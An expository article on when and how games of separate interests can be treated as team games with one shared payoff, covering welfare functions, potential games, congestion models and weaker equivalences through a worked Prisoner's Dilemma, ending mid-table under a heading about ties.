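# Rewriting a game of separate interests as a team game with one shared payoff function

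## Three ways to turn a game of separate interests into a team game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Each person, called a player, has payoffs, which are numbers that rank the possible results from that player's point of view. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs may agree, conflict or do both. For example, two firms that compete on price would each like to undercut the other, but neither wants a price war. In a common-payoff game, also called a team game or identical-interest game, all players have the same payoff function, so a result that is better for one is better for all.

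Team games are far easier to analyse, which is the main reason to rewrite other games as team games. Economists have used them since the 1950s to model firms and other organisations. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, explains that this "team theory" sets aside the different goals of an organisation's members in order to study their different information and tasks. Ui says the common goal is a technical requirement that keeps the mathematics tractable. Programmers can use team games more directly. As Chu and Halpern point out in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, someone who writes all the agents in a distributed computer system can give them one goal.

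Nobody programs firms or countries, so to treat their game as a team game, an analyst has to find a shared payoff function that already fits their incentives, replace their payoffs with such a function, or add payments and punishments that lead them to act as a team would. Discussions of the subject often conflate these methods, although they are used to answer different questions.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

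A strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, adds that time is absent from the model. Each player chooses once, without knowing what the others have chosen.

A player's strategy can be pure, meaning a single action, or mixed, meaning a probability distribution over actions, such as tossing a coin to choose between two of them. The payoff from mixed strategies is the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

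A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff possible against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Some of these games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, and some have several equilibria.

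Equilibrium is defined from each player's own point of view. An outside observer may want to know whether the result is any good, and the least controversial standard is Pareto optimality. A choice of strategies is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes some player better off without making another worse off. In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) explain the standard's appeal by asking the reader to imagine receiving every player's payoff as money, each in a different currency, without knowing any of the exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and three of another are still better than nine and three, but you cannot tell whether they are better than nine and four. The Pareto standard likewise leaves such pairs unranked.

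### The running Prisoner's Dilemma

Two people work on a joint project, and each can cooperate (work hard) or defect (slack off). In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| Player 1 defects | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 6 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore better whatever the other does, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, in mixed strategies as well as pure ones. It is also the only cell of the four that is not Pareto optimal, because both players would prefer the 6 they get from mutual cooperation. (The lopsided cells do count as Pareto optimal: any move away from them costs the lone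 defector something.)

The order of the payoffs, 9 > 6 > 1 > 0, makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that some definitions also require mutual cooperation to pay more than the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here that average is 4.5, so the game meets this requirement, and mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function is a rule that turns all players' payoffs into one number. Three are in common use, and Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, state them for two players with expected payoffs V₁ and V₂:

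- utilitarian welfare is the sum, V₁ + V₂;
- Nash welfare is the product, V₁ × V₂;
- egalitarian welfare is the smaller of the two, min(V₁, V₂), with the choice restricted to Pareto-optimal results.

A welfare maximiser is a choice of strategies that gives the chosen function its highest value. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation maximises all three functions. It has a sum of 12, a product of 36 and a minimum of 6, and every other cell has a much lower product and minimum.

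That agreement depends largely on the symmetry of the game. Stastny and colleagues give a small example in which the sum, minimum and product disagree. Two people want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach they get 4 and 1, if both choose Stravinsky they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. The sum is higher for Bach (5 against 4), while the minimum is higher for Stravinsky (2 against 1). The product is 4 for either concert, but the pair can raise it to 4.5 by letting a fair coin that both can see pick the concert, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Randomizing can never raise the sum above its best pure-strategy value because, as *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) notes, the expected total from any mixture is a weighted average of the totals from pure strategies.

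A second difficulty is that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, can change which outcome maximises welfare, even though it leaves that player's preferences unchanged, including those over gambles. Shoham and Leyton-Brown suggest multiplying player 1's payoffs by 1,000. In the running game, the total for mutual cooperation then becomes 6,006, but the total when player 1 alone defects becomes 9,000, so the sum is highest when player 2 works and gets nothing. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant does not change which outcome has the highest product, but adding a constant can. If 100 is added to all of player 1's payoffs, the product peaks at 900, where player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. Neither change affects the equilibrium. Adding or multiplying payoffs across players therefore requires an assumption about how to compare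 them, and nothing in the original game justifies one.

### Why the best point of a shared function is an equilibrium

Suppose every player receives the same payoff W, and let s be a choice of strategies that maximizes W. If one player switches strategy while the others keep theirs, W cannot rise, so that player gains nothing. Therefore s is a Nash equilibrium.

Chu and Halpern give the same argument and draw two further conclusions. The maximiser is Pareto optimal, since it already gives every player the highest available payoff, and the players don't need to randomise, because of the averaging argument above. Neither conclusion is guaranteed in general-sum games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is also the only outcome that isn't Pareto optimal.

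The two-line proof uses the fact that the deviating player's payoff is W. In the original game that player has a different payoff, and the proof does not rule out that a switch that lowers W raises this payoff, which may well happen.

The running game makes the gap concrete. Give both players the sum of the two original payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 12, 12 | 9, 9 |
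| Player 1 defects | 9, 9 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating now yields 12 rather than 9 if the other player cooperates, and 9 rather than 2 if the other defects, so cooperation is dominant and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. In the original game, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 3 and the other loses 6. The defector's original payoff includes only the gain, while the summed payoff includes both changes and falls by 3. So the theorem holds for the summed game, but mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium of the original.

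If the players instead both received the product of the payoffs in each cell (36, 0, 0 and 1), mutual cooperation would again be an equilibrium. Mutual defection would be one too, because a player who switched to cooperating alone would lower the shared payoff from 1 to 0. Players with the same objective can therefore still end up with 1 instead of 36.

Players can sustain cooperation in this game without full sharing. Osborne sets an exercise in which each player values their own money plus α times the other's. With the running example's payoffs, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 6 + 6α and defecting is worth 9, so cooperating is a best response once α reaches one half. Against a defector, it is a best response once α reaches one eighth. Between these two values, the only pure equilibria are those in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

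Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same thing by adding a multiple of total welfare to each player's payoff and finding the smallest multiple at which some welfare-maximising outcome is a pure-strategy equilibrium. In a case like this one, that multiple is the deviator's gain divided by the fall in total welfare, here 3/3 = 1. Each player then counts their own payoff twice and the other's once, which is equivalent to Osborne's one half. Apt and Schäfer show that several other ways of writing altruism into payoffs convert into theirs by simple formulas. The conversion is less simple for the transformation in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), which applies to strictly positive payoffs and has thresholds that are ratios of logarithms.

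### Representation, replacement and support

In *representation*, the analyst leaves the players' payoffs unchanged and looks for a single function that already describes what each player stands to gain by changing strategy. This is called a potential function. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, observes that in many applications players respond to incentives "as though they have a common payoff function", even where their interests conflict a good deal. Ui states that when a potential function exists, the game has the same Nash equilibria as the team game in which everyone receives the potential. The running Prisoner's Dilemma has a potential function, which peaks at mutual defection even though both players would do better by cooperating, because it tracks the players' incentives to deviate rather than the common good.

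*Replacement* discards the original payoffs and gives every player the same welfare function, as in the summed table. It addresses what the players would choose if they all cared about this one measure, which is a question about an ideal or a design. Apt and Schäfer similarly distinguish descriptive measures, which take the payoff functions as they are, from their own normative measure, which concerns how to change them. There is no objection to replacement when someone actually sets the players' objectives, and an outsider can use it to decide what to recommend. But it gives no basis for predicting what self-interested players will do, so the summed table is no evidence that the two people on the joint project will work hard.

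In one case, changing the payoffs corrects a mistake. Experimenters write down the money that subjects can win, which may not be the subjects' actual payoff. Osborne reports an experiment in which 78% of subjects defected in the last ten of twenty rounds, against changing opponents. Some of the cooperation may have come from subjects who cared about the other player, though Osborne says it may also have come from inexperience. If a subject does value the other player's winnings, the money table misdescribes that subject's game, and adding those winnings to the payoff describes it more accurately.

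Researchers who train learning agents literally replace each agent's reward. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each of n agents keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the average of all rewards, and the game becomes a team game. In one of their environments, agents harvest apples that regrow only while some are left. When trained on individual rewards, groups of two to four agents sustained the supply, while groups of five to seven exhausted it. The amount of sharing needed varies between such problems. In *SocialJax* (2025), a test suite of the same kind, every environment required some exchange of rewards for good results, and one open harvesting environment required a fully common reward.

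*Support* keeps the players self-interested but adds something to the game that makes the welfare maximum worth choosing for each of them. Suppose a third party fines anyone who defects on the joint project 4 units. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 instead of 9, which is less than the 6 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −3, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Any fine above 3 makes cooperating the better choice in both cases, and if both players respond to it, nobody ever pays. The players still have separate payoffs, so this is not a common-payoff game, but each of them now does what a team member would. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies a regulator who cannot dictate the agents' strategies but can tax or subsidise each agent according to what all of them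 do. The regulator aims to move the equilibrium to a Pareto-efficient one with higher welfare.

If no regulator exists, players who meet repeatedly may be able to punish each other. Stastny and colleagues describe a norm as a set of policies that comply with it, a rule for judging whether someone has deviated, and policies for punishing deviators. If the punishment leaves a deviator worse off than compliance would, following the norm is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

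Replacement and support are easy to confuse because the same formula can describe both. Willis and colleagues present their reward sharing as a contract between agents to exchange part of their future rewards, which leaves the agents selfish. The same arithmetic also describes agents who transfer nothing but care about each other. In the running game, either kind of player is willing to cooperate with a cooperator when the share they keep, or the weight they put on their own payoff, is at most two thirds of the total. But a contract also requires the players' agreement, some means of enforcement, and payoffs that one player can transfer to another, such as money or game points, rather than someone's enjoyment of Bach.

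## Games whose incentives match a single function

Representing a game's incentives with a single function requires a potential function, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in general form in *Potential Games* (1996). Most games have none, but the Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example does, as do standard models of road traffic and of firms that compete on output.

### Exact and weighted potentials

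Let uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) be player i's payoff when player i chooses sᵢ and the others choose s₋ᵢ. A function P, which assigns one number to each combination of strategies, is an exact potential if

uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = P(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every two strategies sᵢ and tᵢ of that player, and every choice s₋ᵢ by the others. The left side is what player i gains by switching from sᵢ to tᵢ, and the right side is the change in P. The demanding part is that the same P must work for all players.

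If a potential exists, it is easy to build. *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) describes a procedure that assigns any value to one combination of strategies, then reaches the others by changing one player's strategy at a time and adding that player's change in payoff at each step. In the running game, P can be set to 0 at mutual cooperation. If player 1 defects, their payoff rises from 6 to 9, so P rises to 3. If player 2 then defects, their payoff rises from 0 to 1, so P rises to 4. P also rises to 3 and then 4 if player 2 defects first.

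| Potential P | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0 | 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3 | 4 |

A game's exact potential is fully determined once its value at one combination of strategies is chosen. Suppose P and R are both exact potentials of the same game. When one player switches strategy, P and R change by the same amount, so P − R stays the same. A series of such switches leads from any combination to any other, so P − R is constant. An analyst therefore doesn't have to defend the choice of potential in the way they would have to defend a welfare function that uses the sum of payoffs rather than the product or the minimum.

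A weighted potential allows for players whose payoffs are on different scales. Each player has a fixed positive weight wᵢ, and the condition becomes

uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = wᵢ × [P(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)].

Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 1,000, as in the earlier discussion of welfare functions, destroys the exact potential. Going from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, P would have to rise by 3,001 if player 1 switched first and by 1,003 if player 2 did. But the table above still works as a weighted potential, with w₁ = 1,000 and w₂ = 1, and its highest point is still mutual defection. The highest total payoff, by contrast, moved to a different cell. (There are also ordinal potentials, which match only the direction of each gain and not its size.)

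### A common function plus an opponent-only term

A game has an exact potential precisely when every player's payoff has the form

uᵢ(s) = P(s) + gᵢ(s₋ᵢ),

where s is the full combination of strategies, P is the same for everyone, and gᵢ is an opponent-only term, a part of player i's payoff that depends only on what the others do. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*, take this as their definition of a potential game.

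If payoffs have this form, a switch by player i leaves gᵢ unchanged, so player i's payoff changes by the same amount as P. Conversely, if P is an exact potential, uᵢ and P change by the same amount when player i switches, so the difference gᵢ = uᵢ − P does not depend on player i's own choice.

In the running game, gᵢ is 6 if the other player cooperates and −3 if the other defects. When only one player defects, P is 3, so the defector gets 3 + 6 = 9 and the cooperator gets 3 − 3 = 0. When both players switch from cooperation to defection, P rises by 4 to its maximum, but each player's gᵢ falls by 9, so each player's payoff drops by 5.

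Dropping the terms that depend only on opponents' actions leaves a common-payoff game in which every player receives P. This game is strategically equivalent to the original, meaning that each player's payoffs in the two games differ only by a positive scale factor and one of these terms. The scale factor is 1 for an exact potential and wᵢ for a weighted potential.

The argument that failed for welfare functions works for P. If player i alone switches away from a combination at which P is highest, P cannot rise. Player i's payoff in the original game changes by the same amount as P, or by wᵢ times that amount, so it cannot rise either. The combination is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If there are finitely many players and strategies, P has a highest value among the pure combinations, so the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

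Not every equilibrium maximises P, however. Sandholm notes that a pure combination is an equilibrium exactly when it is a local maximiser, meaning that no player can raise P by switching alone. P may still be higher at a combination that two players could reach only by switching together. The definition of a potential does not settle whether real players tend to end up where P is highest.

The original game and the team game also share their mixed equilibria. If players randomise independently, player i's expected payoff is the expected value of P plus the expected value of gᵢ. The gᵢ term depends only on how the others randomise, so the expected value of P is an exact potential for the game with mixed strategies. This argument does not work in general for ordinal potentials, because it averages gains and losses of different sizes.

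### Testing a game for a potential

The procedure for building P breaks down if two routes to the same combination give different values. Put another way, if players switch one at a time and eventually return to where they began, their gains and losses along the way must add up to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that loops of four steps are enough to check. In such a loop one player switches, a second player switches, the first switches back and then the second switches back, while everyone else stays put. For two players, the condition is that

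[u₁(t₁, s₂) − u₁(s₁, s₂)] + [u₂(t₁, t₂) − u₂(t₁, s₂)] + [u₁(s₁, t₂) − u₁(t₁, t₂)] + [u₂(s₁, s₂) − u₂(s₁, t₂)] = 0

for all strategies s₁ and t₁ of player 1 and s₂ and t₂ of player 2. The running game has only one such loop to check, and its gains are 3 + 1 − 1 − 3 = 0.

Matching Pennies fails the test. Each of two players shows one side of a coin. If the sides match, player 1 wins 1 from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins 1 from player 1. Suppose both show heads. Player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, and then player 1 gains 2 by switching to tails as well. Player 2 then gains 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by following. The coins are back where they started, and the gains add up to 8. An exact potential would have to rise by 8 over these moves and also return to its starting value, which is impossible. A weighted potential can't exist either, because P would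 still have to rise at every step.

Checking loops is laborious when players have many strategies. For two players with n strategies each, Hwang and Rey-Bellet count on the order of n⁴ equations for loops and n² for a test that Sandholm devised for finite games and they extend to continuous ones. For each player's payoff table, the test subtracts from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds the average of the whole table. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two resulting tables are identical. In the running game, both tables reduce to −0.5 for mutual cooperation and mutual defection and 0.5 for the other two cells. In Matching Pennies, every average is zero, so the tables don't change and player 2's is still the negative of player 1's.

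Subtracting the averages also helps explain how a game with so much conflict can have a potential. It removes whatever depends on one player's choice alone and leaves only the interaction between the two choices. The game has an exact potential if this interaction affects both payoffs equally, even if the players disagree about everything else. Every symmetric game with two players and two strategies meets this condition, so every symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma has an exact potential.

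If strategies are numbers from an interval, such as prices or quantities, and payoffs are smooth enough to differentiate twice, there is an easier test, which is also due to Monderer and Shapley. An exact potential exists if and only if, for every pair of players i and j,

∂²uᵢ / ∂sᵢ∂sⱼ = ∂²uⱼ / ∂sᵢ∂sⱼ

at every combination of strategies. The left side measures how a small increase in sⱼ affects player i's benefit from a small increase in sᵢ, and the right side measures the reverse influence. If a potential exists, both sides equal the cross-derivative of P, since differentiating uᵢ with respect to sᵢ eliminates gᵢ. Conversely, for two players, equal cross-derivatives mean that u₁ − u₂ has a cross-derivative of zero, and calculus then allows it to be split into a function of s₂ alone and a function of s₁ alone, say G(s₂) + K(s₁). Rearranging gives u₁ − G(s₂) = u₂ + K(s₁), and this common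 value is the potential.

Contests for a prize usually fail this test. Two rivals spend s₁ and s₂, and each one's chance of winning rises with their own spending and falls with the other's. The two chances always add up to 1, so the two cross-derivatives are equal in size but opposite in sign, and they can match only where both are zero. In most contests they are not zero everywhere, so no exact potential exists. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that these contests are strategically equivalent to zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. This is somewhat surprising, since both rivals would be better off if they could agree to spend less.

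### A potential is not a measure of welfare

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the running example is strategically equivalent to a common-payoff game whose best outcome is mutual defection. This is because P omits the payoff terms that depend only on the opponent's action, and those terms contain each partner's interest in the other's effort.

To see how much this omission can hide, suppose an outsider pays each player 10 whenever the other defects.

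| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 6, 6 | 10, 9 |
| Player 1 defects | 9, 10 | 11, 11 |

Switching to defection still gains a player 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the potential still has the values 0, 3, 3 and 4. But mutual defection now gives both players more than any other cell does. Because P represents both games, P alone is not enough to tell whether the outcome at its peak is the best one for both players, as it is here, or worse for both than mutual cooperation, as it was in the earlier game.

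### Rosenthal's congestion games

The best-known games with a potential are models of congestion. *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* (Rosenthal, 1973) considers n travellers, each of whom picks a path through a network of roads. If xₖ travellers use road k, each bears a cost cₖ(xₖ), such as travel time, and a traveller's total cost is the sum of these costs over the roads on their path. The model also applies to other shared resources, such as communication links.

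Rosenthal's potential is

P = Σₖ [cₖ(1) + cₖ(2) + … + cₖ(xₖ)].

Since travellers want low costs, equilibria are now at the low points of P. Suppose one traveller changes path. For each road they leave, P loses that road's last term, cₖ(xₖ), which was the traveller's cost there. For each road they join, P gains cₖ(xₖ + 1), which is the traveller's new cost there. The terms for roads on both paths stay the same. So the change in P equals the change in that traveller's cost, and any choice of paths that minimises P is a pure equilibrium. Rosenthal points out that the proof does not require costs to rise with traffic.

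An example with two drivers and two roads shows how P differs from total travel time. The narrow road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes each if both do, while the wide road always takes 25 minutes.

| | Total travel time | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the narrow road | 40 | 30 |
| One on each road | 35 | 35 |
| Both on the wide road | 50 | 50 |

Total time is lowest with one car on each road, but the driver on the wide road can save 5 minutes by moving to the narrow one. The move also lowers P by 5, since P does not include the 10 minutes that the other driver loses. P can be read as the total time the cars would take if they joined each road one after another and each were slowed only by the cars already there. When both cars are on the narrow road, the first therefore counts for 10 minutes, although its driver actually spends 20.

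Rosenthal also gives an example of an equilibrium that does not minimise P. Two drivers leave the same place for different destinations, and each can start on either of two roads. Each driver's cost on a road is the square of the number of cars on it, and the second driver has an extra cost of 1 after taking the second road. If the first driver takes the first road and the second driver takes the second, their costs are 1 and 2. Neither wants to move, since sharing a road would cost 4. If both switched roads, each would have a cost of 1 and P would fall from 3 to 2, but neither driver can achieve this by moving alone.

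The result depends on each player controlling one vehicle. Rosenthal gives an example with no pure equilibrium, in which a dispatcher sends out two vehicles to minimise the sum of their costs while an independent driver uses the same network. The dispatcher cares about the delay that one vehicle causes the other, which Rosenthal's potential does not include.

Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential P is isomorphic to a congestion game, meaning that the two have the same payoffs once the strategies are relabelled. One such congestion game has a facility for each combination of strategies s, which pays P(s) to each user if all n players use it and nothing otherwise. A player uses every facility whose combination includes their chosen strategy. When the players choose s, the facility for s is the only one they all use, so each of them receives P(s). Further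 facilities, one for each player i and each s₋ᵢ, supply the opponent-only terms by paying gᵢ(s₋ᵢ) to a lone user and nothing otherwise. Player i always uses these facilities, and any other player uses one if their choice differs from their strategy in its s₋ᵢ. Player i is therefore alone there exactly when the others choose s₋ᵢ.

These facilities do not resemble roads. Some give a payoff of zero unless every player uses them, and in the running game one would give two defectors a payoff of 4 each. The theorem shows that the two classes of games have the same mathematical form, but it does not imply that every potential game involves congestion in the everyday sense.

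### What drivers and firms jointly maximise

Economists were looking for functions of this kind well before Monderer and Shapley gave a general definition. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's report *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955, published as a book by Yale University Press in 1956) studied drivers who choose their own routes through a congested network. In equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. According to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, the book's central achievement was an optimisation problem whose solution meets these conditions, so that one calculation could stand in for the separate decisions of many drivers. The method used conditions for a maximum under constraints that Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had recently derived.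 Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, believes this was the first time economists used those conditions to formulate a new problem.

For a fixed number of trips, the function to minimise is the sum over roads of the integral of cₖ(t) from 0 to xₖ, the continuous counterpart of Rosenthal's sum. Beckmann and his co-authors also let the number of trips depend on their cost, and they analysed minimising total travel cost as a separate problem with a different solution. Rosenthal objected to treating traffic as infinitely divisible. In one of his examples, six travellers each have a private road that costs 40 times the square of its traffic, and all can use a shared road that costs 7 plus its traffic. If travellers could split themselves, each would send half by each road, so the shared road would carry 3 and either route would cost 10. Because they can't split,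 all six take the shared road, which costs each of them 13, compared with 40 on a private road.

The reformulation also requires symmetry, meaning that traffic on one road must affect the cost of a second road just as traffic on the second affects the cost of the first. This condition is closely related to the cross-derivative test. It holds automatically in the original model because the cost of a road depends only on its own traffic. Boyce and colleagues describe how later researchers used variational inequalities to handle asymmetric cases, where no such optimisation problem exists.

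Beckmann and his co-authors noted that an equilibrium in mechanics, like their traffic equilibrium, is often the solution of a maximisation or minimisation problem. They remarked that this had led to "some speculation about nature's grand design". In traffic, each driver is only trying to shorten their own trip, with no overall design in mind.

Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked whether the firms in an oligopoly act as if they were maximising a single "fictitious" objective function. A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive market of selfish firms behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare. An oligopoly, in which a few firms compete and each takes account of the others, lies between these cases. Slade derived necessary and sufficient conditions for the equilibria to look, to an outside observer, like the solution of a single optimisation problem.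 She also found that equilibria that do not maximise the function are generically unstable, which gives some reason to treat the function as more than a computational trick.

The standard example is a market in which each firm i chooses an output qᵢ, the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, and firm i has production costs Cᵢ(qᵢ). For every pair of firms, both cross-derivatives of profit equal −b, so an exact potential exists. The firms' own costs have no effect on the test and can differ in any way. The shape of demand matters much more, because if price is not a straight-line function of total output, the cross-derivatives are equal only when the two firms produce the same amount or at points where demand happens not to curve. With straight-line demand, the potential is

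P = aQ − b Σᵢ qᵢ² − b Σᵢ﹤ⱼ qᵢqⱼ − Σᵢ Cᵢ(qᵢ),

where the middle sum runs over each pair of firms once. Monderer and Shapley presented this function in their 1996 paper, asked what the firms were jointly trying to maximise, and admitted that they had no answer.

P can be related to quantities that economists recognise. The industry's total profit equals P minus b Σᵢ﹤ⱼ qᵢqⱼ. Total surplus, which is profit plus the amount consumers save by paying less than they would have been willing to, equals P plus (b/2) Σᵢ qᵢ². With a single firm there are no pairs, so P is the monopolist's profit. With many small firms the squares become negligible and P approaches total surplus, as Slade's comparison with competitive markets would suggest. Between these extremes, P equals neither total profit nor total surplus. For example, if the price is 12 − Q and production is free, total profit is highest at an output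 of 6 and total surplus at an output of 12. Two competing firms produce 4 each, which maximises P, but neither the firms acting together nor their customers would choose the resulting total of 8.

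## Weaker forms of equivalence and what each preserves

An exact potential depends on equalities between payoffs, which a small change can break. If player 1 got 9.1 instead of 9 for defecting alone in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the gains around the game's only loop would sum to 0.1 rather than zero, and no exact potential would exist. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *Regular Potential Games*, point out that games with exact potentials have measure zero among all games of the same size, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs almost certainly has no exact potential. Yet the extra 0.1 gives neither player a reason to play differently. Weaker forms of equivalence to a common-payoff game tolerate such changes but preserve less of the original game.

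### From strategic to best-response equivalence

Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, compare games by what a player would choose given a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the other players' strategies. Their strongest relation is strategic equivalence, which they call von Neumann-Morgenstern equivalence. The other two are weaker:

- Two games are better-response equivalent if, for every belief and every pair of a player's strategies, they agree on which strategy is better.
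- Two games are best-response equivalent if, for every belief, they agree on which strategies are best.

Strategic equivalence implies better-response equivalence, because multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant or adding a term that depends only on opponents' strategies doesn't change how the player's own strategies compare. Better-response equivalence implies best-response equivalence, because a best strategy is one that no other strategy beats. A game has a weighted potential exactly when it is strategically equivalent to a common-payoff game. Morris and Ui define better-response and best-response potentials the same way, replacing strategic equivalence with the corresponding weaker relation.

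Better-response equivalence allows more than strategic equivalence mainly when some strategies are dominated. Here is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 2's payoffs differ from those of the running example:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| Player 1 defects | 9, 0 | 1, 3 |

Player 1 still gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, but player 2 gains 1 and 3 in the same cases. A weighted potential with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to rise from mutual cooperation to mutual defection by 3/w₁ + 3/w₂ if player 1 switched first and by 1/w₁ + 1/w₂ if player 2 did. The first sum is three times the second for any positive weights, so the game has no weighted potential. But both players prefer to defect whatever they believe the other will do, and the same is true in a team game that pays each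 of them the number of defectors. That number is therefore a better-response potential.

Morris and Ui show that if no strategy is dominated, better-response equivalence is the same as strategic equivalence, apart from games with coincidental payoffs. The beliefs at which a player is indifferent between two strategies determine the payoff differences between them, up to a scale factor. The payoff difference between strategies 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, so the rescaled differences still add up only if they all have the same scale factor.

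Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that among rules for changing payoffs entry by entry, only those that define strategic equivalence preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. For example, squaring the payoffs in the concert example (4 and 1 for Bach, 2 each for Stravinsky, nothing if the two people go separately) keeps the pure equilibria but moves the mixed one, because player 1 is now indifferent between the concerts when player 2 chooses Bach with probability 1/5 rather than 1/3. A looser change of payoffs can still preserve equilibria in a particular game if it relies on how that game works.

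### The same best responses with different better responses

Morris and Ui's example is a symmetric game for two players with three strategies each. The rows are a player's own strategies, the columns are the opponent's, and x and y are any positive numbers.

| Own payoff | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | x | −x | −2x |
| Play 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Play 3 | −2y | −y | y |

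Let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be the probabilities that a player assigns to the opponent's strategies. Strategy 1 is at least as good as strategy 2 if π₁ ≥ π₂ + 2π₃, and strategy 3 is at least as good as strategy 2 if π₃ ≥ π₂ + 2π₁. Neither condition contains x or y. The two conditions can't both hold, so whenever strategy 1 beats strategy 2 it also beats strategy 3, and whenever strategy 3 beats strategy 2 it also beats strategy 1. The best responses are therefore the same for all positive x and y.

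The comparison between strategies 1 and 3 does depend on x and y. Strategy 1 is at least as good as strategy 3 if

(x + 2y)π₁ ≥ (x − y)π₂ + (2x + y)π₃.

Suppose a player assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the opponent's three strategies. With x = y = 1, strategy 1 has an expected payoff of −0.6 and strategy 3 has −0.9. With x = 3 and y = 1, strategy 1 drops to −1.8, which makes strategy 3 the better of the two. Strategy 2 has a payoff of 0 and is the best response in both games. Morris and Ui find that the game is better-response equivalent to the version with x = y = 1 only if x = y.

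The version with x = y = 1 has an exact potential, which is 1 if both players choose the same strategy, −2 if one chooses strategy 1 and the other strategy 3, and 0 otherwise. If x and y differ, the game has no exact or weighted potential. But the same function is still a best-response potential and identifies all the equilibria, including the mixed ones.

This works because strategies 1 and 3 are never both best responses to the same belief. The gain from moving between strategies 1 and 2 can therefore have one scale factor, x, and the gain from moving between 2 and 3 another, y. Morris and Ui generalise this to games in which strategies, such as quantities, have a natural order and a player's expected payoff has a single peak under every belief. Diminishing returns guarantee a single peak. In these games, multiplying the gain from each step up the order by its own positive factor leaves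 every best response unchanged.

Morris and Ui's result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator gives the players private recommendations, possibly linked by a common random draw, and no player gains by ignoring theirs. Abraham Neyman had shown that if a game has a smooth, strictly concave potential, its only correlated equilibrium is the potential maximiser. Morris and Ui extend this to every game obtained from such a game by rescaling the steps, even if the new game has no potential.

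### Ordinal, generalised ordinal and best-response potentials

Other forms of equivalence ignore beliefs and consider only what each player prefers when the others' pure strategies are known. A function P is an ordinal potential if a switch by one player raises that player's payoff exactly when it raises P. P is a generalised ordinal potential if every switch that raises the player's payoff raises P, though P may also rise when the player is indifferent.

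*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) represents players' incentives as a diagram with a point for each combination of pure strategies and an arrow for each switch that a single player would want to make. Pure equilibria are the points that no arrow leaves. In games without ties, an ordinal potential exists if and only if the arrows never form a cycle. If a game without ties has an ordinal potential, small changes in payoffs preserve it because they don't reverse any arrows.

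Ties are what separate ordinal from generalised ordinal potentials, as in this game:

| | Left | Right |
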